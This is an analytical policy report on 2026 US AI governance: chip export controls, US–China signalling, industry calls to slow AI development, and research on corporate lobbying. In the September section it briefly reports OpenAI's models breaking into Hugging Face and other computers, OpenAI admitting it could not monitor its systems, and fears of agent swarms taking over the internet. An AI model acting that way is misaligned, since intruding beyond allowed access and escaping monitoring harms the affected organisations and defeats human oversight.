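The rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this gap. Lawmakers had doubted that export law covered remote access, so the rule controls the chips themselves. Anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

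"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million points on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though buyers headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement. It repeals most of Biden's Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

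### Security, money or bargaining

US officials approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, so keeping computing power from Chinese developers cannot have been their only aim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the sales help China develop better frontier models. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, around thirteen times what a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

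A narrower security aim fits both policies better. Officials may have been willing to let China have good chips as long as American companies had better ones. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which the United States still won't sell to China, although foreign data centres can rent them out.

The 25% tariff does not serve that aim. Like the clause about railway stations in Stigler's truck limits, it makes more sense if the policy had another purpose, in this case revenue. Nvidia had lobbied for months, and it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A country can also sell chips to keep a rival dependent. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack".

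There is also direct evidence of bargaining. Officials who had described the H20 as a security risk in April were using it as a concession by July. Lutnick said the government had included renewed H20 sales in a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. Trump announced the H200 sales after meeting President Xi Jinping.

The November rule is harder to explain as a concession or a way to make money, because it restricts Nvidia's sales in five more countries. If Washington had wanted to trade the rule for something, it would more likely have threatened it first. Instead, it announced the rule as Trump left for Asia, and the rule took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Washington could still trade it away, however. The 90 days run out in mid-February 2027, while the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi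 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Washington weakens the rule in return for a longer truce, the security explanation will be much less convincing.

A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, may explain the rule's timing. Megaspeed was under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to the company. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

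The announcement doesn't quite fit that account. BIS (2026), the Commerce agency that issued the rule, described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If Commerce had wanted credit, it probably wouldn't have attributed the rule to others. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and said he understood both sides. He also suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

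The sales best fit financial and bargaining motives, while the November rule best fits a security motive, and different officials pushed for each. An observer in Beijing who assumed that a single actor had made both decisions would probably see either a trap or bad faith.

### How each side interprets the other

Chinese officials described the November rule as an act of bad faith. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion" that unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry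 also asked for talks. Both statements are weak evidence of China's intentions until it acts on them.

China's treatment of the H200 is more informative because it deprived Chinese companies of computing power they badly needed. Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and around 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong. Reuters attributed the decision to a wish to depend less on American technology. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and had not said why. Chinese officials seem to have taken the talk of addiction seriously, although they may also have wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

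American officials and analysts are just as suspicious of China. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's language about "strategic stability" as an attempt to buy time and head off new export controls. A Fudan University commentary, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), said the meeting put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing.

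The two governments have since reached modest agreements. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A matching Chinese statement would be better evidence, because after the May summit the White House listed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

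### Could a state prove that it will not use its advantage?

The most dangerous misreading would be a rival's belief that the United States threatened its survival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, the paper on reassuring rivals discussed at the start, considers what happens if China or another nuclear power comes to believe that AI will give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. A rival that expected the United States to use this advantage to threaten its existence, which the paper calls "trampling", might attack first.

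Patell and Guest think such an advantage may not be possible, and this uncertainty makes reassurance easier. A rival's fear depends on whether the advantage is possible, whether America will get it, and whether America would abuse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival puts these at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the one before. The overall risk is 10%. If American reassurance halves the chance of abuse, the risk falls to 5%, which may be low enough to prevent a war. If the rival is already certain that the advantage is possible and that America will get it, the same reassurance lowers the risk from 40% to 20%, which is still high. Chip controls work against reassurance because they aim to protect America's lead, which makes America more likely to get the advantage.

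The paper distinguishes two ways to make a promise of restraint believable. A government can send costly signals, which still leave it free to break its word, or it can offer foreclosure guarantees, which in the case of the United States would make it very difficult or impossible to trample its rivals even if a later president wanted to.

Costly signals face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. They suggest that the United States put assets in escrow and recover them only if it keeps its promise. But the deposit would have to be worth more to an aggressive government than world dominance, and nobody has tried anything like this on that scale. Ordinary diplomacy is easier but sends a weaker signal, though regular contact gives a rival fresh evidence about whether American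 aims are changing. The new incident channel could provide some of that contact.

A foreclosure guarantee could mean building AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable. A model that refuses to design a weapon might still do research that leads to one, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that such limits would be unwelcome. Pentagon officials treated Anthropic's restrictions on two uses as a security risk, while this guarantee would require the government to want restrictions it couldn't remove.

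Verification may be the hardest part. China would have to confirm that the American models it knew about were safe and that there were no others. Patell and Guest think the second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States to rule out secret data centres. The US government now wants foreign data centres to identify their Chinese customers, but it has shown no sign of offering China similar information about data centres in the United States.

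They conclude that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might reassure a rival unsure about American power and intentions. They recommend starting with measures that don't need new technology, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. A developer could later delete that commitment, so its value as a signal would depend on how hard the government made it to remove.

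## Who asked whom to slow down in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the heads of five leading AI companies said AI development should slow down, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. By December, the US National Security Agency had reportedly asked two of those companies to pause one kind of research, and neither announced a pause.

### Ten days in September

OpenAI released a model called Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that moments before Brockman spoke, OpenAI had admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems.

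On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that spread far beyond the industry. Joe Benton, who had also just left Anthropic, told Reuters that there was "no way to oversee" models at the scale companies were training them. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

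Amodei published his own call for a slowdown on 12 September. Bensinger and Seetharaman report that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also called for slower development.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, because each generation of models helps to build the next. This is called recursive self-improvement. His other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

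1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other developers. Nobody could check a promised slowdown without this kind of access. Under the plan, companies could keep training models but would spend longer on safety, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

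Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or launch cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. That is a reasonable argument, but his company's competitive position had also changed. A pause in 2023 would have kept Anthropic behind OpenAI, while a joint slowdown in 2026 would help preserve its lead.

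Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked the government to help with international coordination, a narrower request than Amodei's.

A company gives up little by supporting a *joint* slowdown. Amodei wrote that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in the lead would like to keep its position, and a company behind it would like the leader to wait. Both could therefore support the plan for selfish reasons, and they would give up almost nothing by doing so if governments never arranged a slowdown. OpenAI's decision to release Astra is better evidence of its priorities at the time, because it would have given something up by waiting.

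### The official replies

Trump first responded on 13 September by blaming "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) also quotes him asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

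Under Stigler's theory, industries often ask for regulation but seldom for the kind that would ruin them. If Trump was right about the effects, the request was therefore strong evidence that the executives meant it. His adviser David Sacks instead presented the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The two objections do not fit together well, because it would be strange for companies to stage a ploy that bankrupted them. Coxon had also accused Anthropic of recklessness while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Anthropic probably did not want.

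Trump seems to have seen some danger in AI, since in the same series of posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He may believe that people can misuse a model but not that a model could take over. He also had an economic reason to play down the risk, because stocks slipped that Monday at the prospect of companies building fewer data centres. But AI was becoming a political liability for him before the midterms, so he probably wasn't just telling voters what they wanted to hear.

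Twenty countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI oversight. Such statements do not bind their signatories, so the EU's formal requests to developers that autumn are better evidence of its intentions.

On 29 September, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it is voluntary. Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

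The signatures are very weak evidence of who wanted to slow down. Nvidia signed the same accord as Anthropic, though two weeks earlier its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm about AI. The accord did include part of the first step Amodei wanted, as a voluntary measure. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### Objections from outside the industry

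Some critics accepted that frontier AI was dangerous but objected to the people offering to manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time (an IPO). In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

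Karpf also attacked the essay's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf argued that those supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR has no such power, and it can tell the public what it finds only as far as its agreement with the company allows. Anthropic's later refusal to give British MPs the full version of a METR report supports his point.

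The second step has a legal problem because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply together. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The request alone doesn't show whether a company is sincere, since a company that wants to slow down with its rivals might need an exemption, and one that wants to weaken competition could use it too.

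Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei wants to lead the industry so that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the example they set doesn't justify speeding up the field.

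### What the companies did next

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026). The company also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

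Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead. That is a significant loss, and Anthropic accepted it without any promise that its rivals would wait too. But only Anthropic knows its original schedule, and a company that was short of chips or behind with its preparations could describe the same delay as caution. The embedded evaluators may be able to settle this, since their employee-like access could let them see when the company had planned to start.

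Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei described the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If three models a year qualified, the waits would total six weeks. Anthropic calls the rule experimental and seems to decide for itself which models count.

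Neither company visibly slowed its releases. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two months after Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Fable 5.2. These releases are weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because a delay in pretraining affects releases only months later. OpenAI is harder to defend unless it also slowed work that outsiders cannot see.

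Anthropic went public in November. According to Basu, its leaked prospectus had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because American companies selling shares must disclose serious risks and investors can sue if they don't. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not leave it short of money. Basu also cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

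Amodei's November essay is more specific about legislation than the September one. He wants a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions could cost Anthropic money. Amodei also backs three bills on AI chips, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which he presents as ways to restrain China. They would mainly burden chip sellers and Chinese developers, so his support for them is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept limits on itself.

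### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), from the Associated Press, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

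The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still hand over a document that the rules protect. It would help to know what the researchers shared, whether OpenAI's arrangement with METR covered it, and how the company had treated other employees who broke the same rules. Whatever OpenAI intended, its remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell METR. A company that wanted outside scrutiny could reduce that harm by publishing clear rules on what employees may share with evaluators.

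### The NSA's request and the companies' answer

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), adds that the agency wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

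Anthropic and OpenAI replied publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Their September calls for a slowdown were a different request, so this is less inconsistent than it looks. Amodei wanted more time to make models safe, whereas stopping this research could leave defenders unaware of flaws that others will find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies.

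The NSA's motive is also uncertain. It works in both defence and spying, so it could want a pause either to repair the weaknesses first or to keep them for its own use. If it helps maintainers of encryption software fix the flaws quickly, the first explanation becomes more likely. By continuing the research, the companies keep a valuable capability and possibly also help defenders. They may have paused some of the work without announcing it, since attackers could learn from an announcement where to look.

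### Restraint or favourable rules

Companies that want restraint can make the same speeches as companies that want rules to suit themselves, but the two would probably act differently in the situations below.

| Situation | A company that wants restraint | A company that wants favourable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Congress considers emergency powers over dangerous models, as in the FRONTIER Act | Supports a power that could stop its own release | Praises the bill but asks for a power too narrow to use |
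| Congress decides what happens to state laws | Accepts a federal floor | Wants federal law to replace stricter state laws |
| Congress considers lawsuits over AI harms | Leaves companies liable for carelessness | Wants obeying the law to be a full defence |
| Companies seek an antitrust exemption | Limits it to safety, with officials supervising | Wants it broad, with private meetings |
| A rival is about to overtake the company | Keeps its waiting period | Shortens it, or decides that its new model doesn't count |

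Anthropic has taken the first of the two positions on state laws and liability. In its June blueprint, written before these events, OpenAI called for Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks. A company could still have good reason to object to the wording of an emergency power. After the export directive in June, for example, Anthropic could fairly ask for a hearing or an appeal.

The last situation would be the most informative, because a company has the most to lose by keeping the waiting period when a rival is about to pass it. Anthropic has said it would postpone pretraining further if necessary, but it was in the lead when it made that promise.

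## What studies of lobbying and public comments have measured

Disputes that reach the newspapers are probably unusual, so they cannot show how often officials do what AI companies want. Researchers have tried to measure this by interviewing experts, classifying news stories and counting the comments people submit to government agencies. They have learned a fair amount about how companies try to influence AI policy, but much less about how often those attempts succeed.

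### The channels that experts named

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how industry influences AI policy. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics, and think-tank staff in the United States, Britain and the EU. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

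| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
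| Media capture | 7 | Shaping the coverage that officials and voters see |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

These numbers measure how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how well it works. Showing interviewees a ready-made table may also have prompted them to mention channels they would otherwise have forgotten. The interviews took place before the SB 1047 veto and before AI investors set up large campaign groups, so donations would probably rank higher today.

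Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the fear that Stigler's theory suggests, of companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought that legal barriers to entry hardly mattered in a business with "billion-dollar training runs". A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force their rivals to match it. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

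In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious readings of laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. The total depends on what journalists chose to report, and a claim about red tape can fit a pattern even if legislators ignored it. EU legislators heard many such claims and still passed the AI Act.

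Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight, during which Altman asked for licensing. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. That gave companies a good chance to set the agenda, but no licensing law followed.

### What people write to the government

Public comments are easier to study than private meetings because American agencies publish most of them. An agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, let anyone comment, and consider the comments before issuing the final version. Agencies also request information on subjects where they have not yet proposed anything.

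The White House received 10,068 comments in early 2025 when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort them by type of sender and general outlook, and read 45 closely. Frontier developers and internet platforms mostly emphasised speed and competition, while older suppliers of business software talked more about responsible use. Hardly any companies argued for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. Because companies' positions differed, a claim that "industry" got its way needs to specify which part of the industry it means.

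The model that did the sorting was instructed to count trade associations, and companies such as JPMorgan, as civil society, which blurs the contrast between industry and everyone else. The paper also came out a month before the plan, so it describes what people wanted but not how much of it the plan included.

In the most detailed study of AI comments, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They kept only those strongly related to AI that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, which gave them 13,698 comments. After they removed comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), copies from mass campaigns, and files they could not process, 2,664 remained.

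The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that had commented several times.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
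| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Business | The baseline, about four in a comment of typical length |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as the companies they tend to represent, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their associations. About 42% of research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and no type of commenter clearly relied on them more than the others.

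Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The researchers write in their discussion section that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their tables show that universities do so far more often. Companies stood out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64% of their citations to their own research. That figure comes from only 117 citations, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further work.

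Tran and colleagues measured who supplies evidence, which does not show who has influence. They did not trace any of this evidence into a rule and do not know what effect the citations had on regulators. Many of the 40 files have not produced a regulation.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that well-resourced companies can gain an advantage over regulators through the volume of technical information they submit. She called this information capture. Tran and colleagues present their result as a challenge to this idea. They found little support for the view that public comments alone produce information capture in AI, because businesses cited less of every kind of evidence than most other organisations did.

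That is a fair reading, with two reservations. Adjusting for length leaves out part of Wagner's concern, since a company that writes three times as much can overwhelm an agency while citing little per page. A count of citations also can't detect what a company leaves out, and a company's main advantage may lie in unpublished facts, such as how its newest model performed in internal tests. Companies withholding information came up in nine of Wei's interviews, while companies sending too much came up in only one.

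The label in the paper's title, "honest brokers", is more doubtful. It means people who widen the options in front of a decision-maker, and Tran and colleagues apply it to civil society groups because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a campaign group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single demand, and the researchers acknowledge that their data does not record which options a comment endorses.

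### How often comments change rules

Research on other industries comes closer to measuring influence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of more than 30 federal rules. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of the rules. Earlier studies had found little sign that industry had disproportionate influence, so the question was not settled. But later work by Susan Yackee and others also found an advantage for well-resourced groups.

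Counting how often an agency mentions a company's comment is a poor substitute for comparing texts. Alexander Love's study, as described by Tran and colleagues, covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love explains as a way to make a rule easier to defend in court.

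Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split proposed rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They matched 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings to the obligations they addressed, then checked whether each obligation had changed in the final rule. Software did most of this work, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

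The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Much of this gap could come from differences between rules rather than responsiveness to comments, because a controversial rule may attract many comments and also need a lot of rewriting. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for those with at least five commenters. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the result is consistent with no effect. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

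Opposition didn't seem to matter much either. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations that someone had opposed and 68.3% of those that someone had supported, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Organisations' comments clustered on obligations that the agency reworded without changing their substance. Fan and Yao think organisations and individuals mostly comment on different kinds of rules, so this pattern doesn't show that agencies ignore organisations. Fan and Yao also had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Their main method attributed 29% of comments to organisations, and a stricter one attributed 14%.

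These results are from environmental rules, and the method can detect only changes made after an agency publishes its proposal. If a company persuades officials before publication, the proposal already contains the company's preferred wording and the comparison misses that influence. Agenda-setting, the channel Wei's interviewees named most often, mostly happens at that earlier stage.

Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for frontier AI laws. There are few federal rules to study, but California and New York have published enough versions of their bills for someone to try it.

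### Safety as a way to weaken rules, or to profit from them

Some scholars focus on what AI safety work does for the companies that pay for it. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) start from legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people can lower the cost of a law by avoiding it or getting it changed. They think AI companies use technology to do both. For example, a messaging company that encrypts its users' messages protects their privacy and also avoids the expense of answering official requests for messages it cannot read.

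Yew and Judge argue that frontier AI companies describe their safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will add these protections", while describing the science of testing as too young for detailed laws. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 response to SB 1047 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had told the government something similar in 2023. Companies then pay for more research, some of it at universities, and the research makes the voluntary promises look more scientific. Yew and Judge think this draws officials towards self-regulation.

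Their evidence consists of examples, which show that safety work can serve this purpose but not how often it does. They don't claim that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere. The statements about immature tests were largely true, and a developer that wanted good regulation might also have made them.

Later events give their argument mixed support. Companies' safety frameworks did not prevent legislation in California and New York, but those states' laws stay close to industry practice, as we would expect if safety practices shape later rules. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for compulsory yearly audits fits the argument less well.

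Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, has nearly the opposite worry, that powerful organisations could use safety regulation to "unjustly enrich themselves", though he accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support it. He describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would be likely to create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. He is warning about a possibility, so his paper doesn't show how often such capture happens. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in Yandle's story, whose sincere campaigning helps the bootleggers.

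Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that legislators should pass very few laws specific to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape any such law, and prefers to rely on general rules about fraud, contracts and injury. But companies can also benefit when legislators do nothing. Wei and colleagues count the absence of regulation as a form of capture if industry influence caused it and the public is worse off, so Dickinson's proposal could lead to the outcome that most of their interviewees feared.

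*Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, adds that large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, although it covered only a very narrow class of advanced models. Companies that wanted strict rules to protect them from newcomers should have welcomed it. The evidence so far therefore suggests that the industry as a whole prefers weak rules to strict ones. It doesn't rule out Metcalf's concern about particular companies, or about future rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow.

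### What a match between a request and a rule can mean

Critics of the July 2025 AI Action Plan disagreed about whose influence it showed. Days before the White House published it, the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other groups launched a rival plan and stated that the official one "is written by Big Tech interests". Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* called the official plan a handout to powerful technology companies, but also said that some experts' messages from the public comments had "reached the White House". IAPP's *AI in every home* noted that the plan went further than commenters had suggested on speeding up permits for data centres. Officials who give an industry more than it asked for in public may have received private requests, or may have wanted the same thing themselves.

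A rule may match a company's request because the company changed officials' minds, because officials reached the same view from the same evidence, or because the company worked out what officials were about to do and asked for that. Such a request has no downside for the company and makes its lobbyists look effective. Anthropic published its transparency proposal in July 2025, a month after California's expert report recommended similar disclosures. SB 53 resembles both, and any of these explanations could account for its resemblance to Anthropic's proposal.

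The share of a company's requests that officials grant doesn't measure its influence. If officials grant six of ten requests but would have granted five of those anyway, the company changed one decision. A cautious company can raise its success rate by requesting only what it expects to get. Another might open with extreme demands, lose most of them, and still end up with a much weaker rule than if it had said nothing.

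Some research designs can separate these explanations better than others.

| Design | What it can help rule out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compare clauses within one rule, as Fan and Yao did | That controversial rules simply attract more comments and more changes | Whether companies objected to clauses that officials already doubted |
| Compare internal drafts from just before and just after a request | That officials had already made the change | Whether evidence or pressure persuaded them |
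| Study requests that independent experts opposed | That officials and the company were following the same expert advice | Whether officials had other reasons, such as cost |
| Show officials the same argument under randomly chosen names | That only the argument mattered | Whether they would behave the same way in a real decision |
| Follow decisions after a company loses a well-connected lobbyist by chance | That officials would have agreed without the contact | Whether the result applies to other companies |

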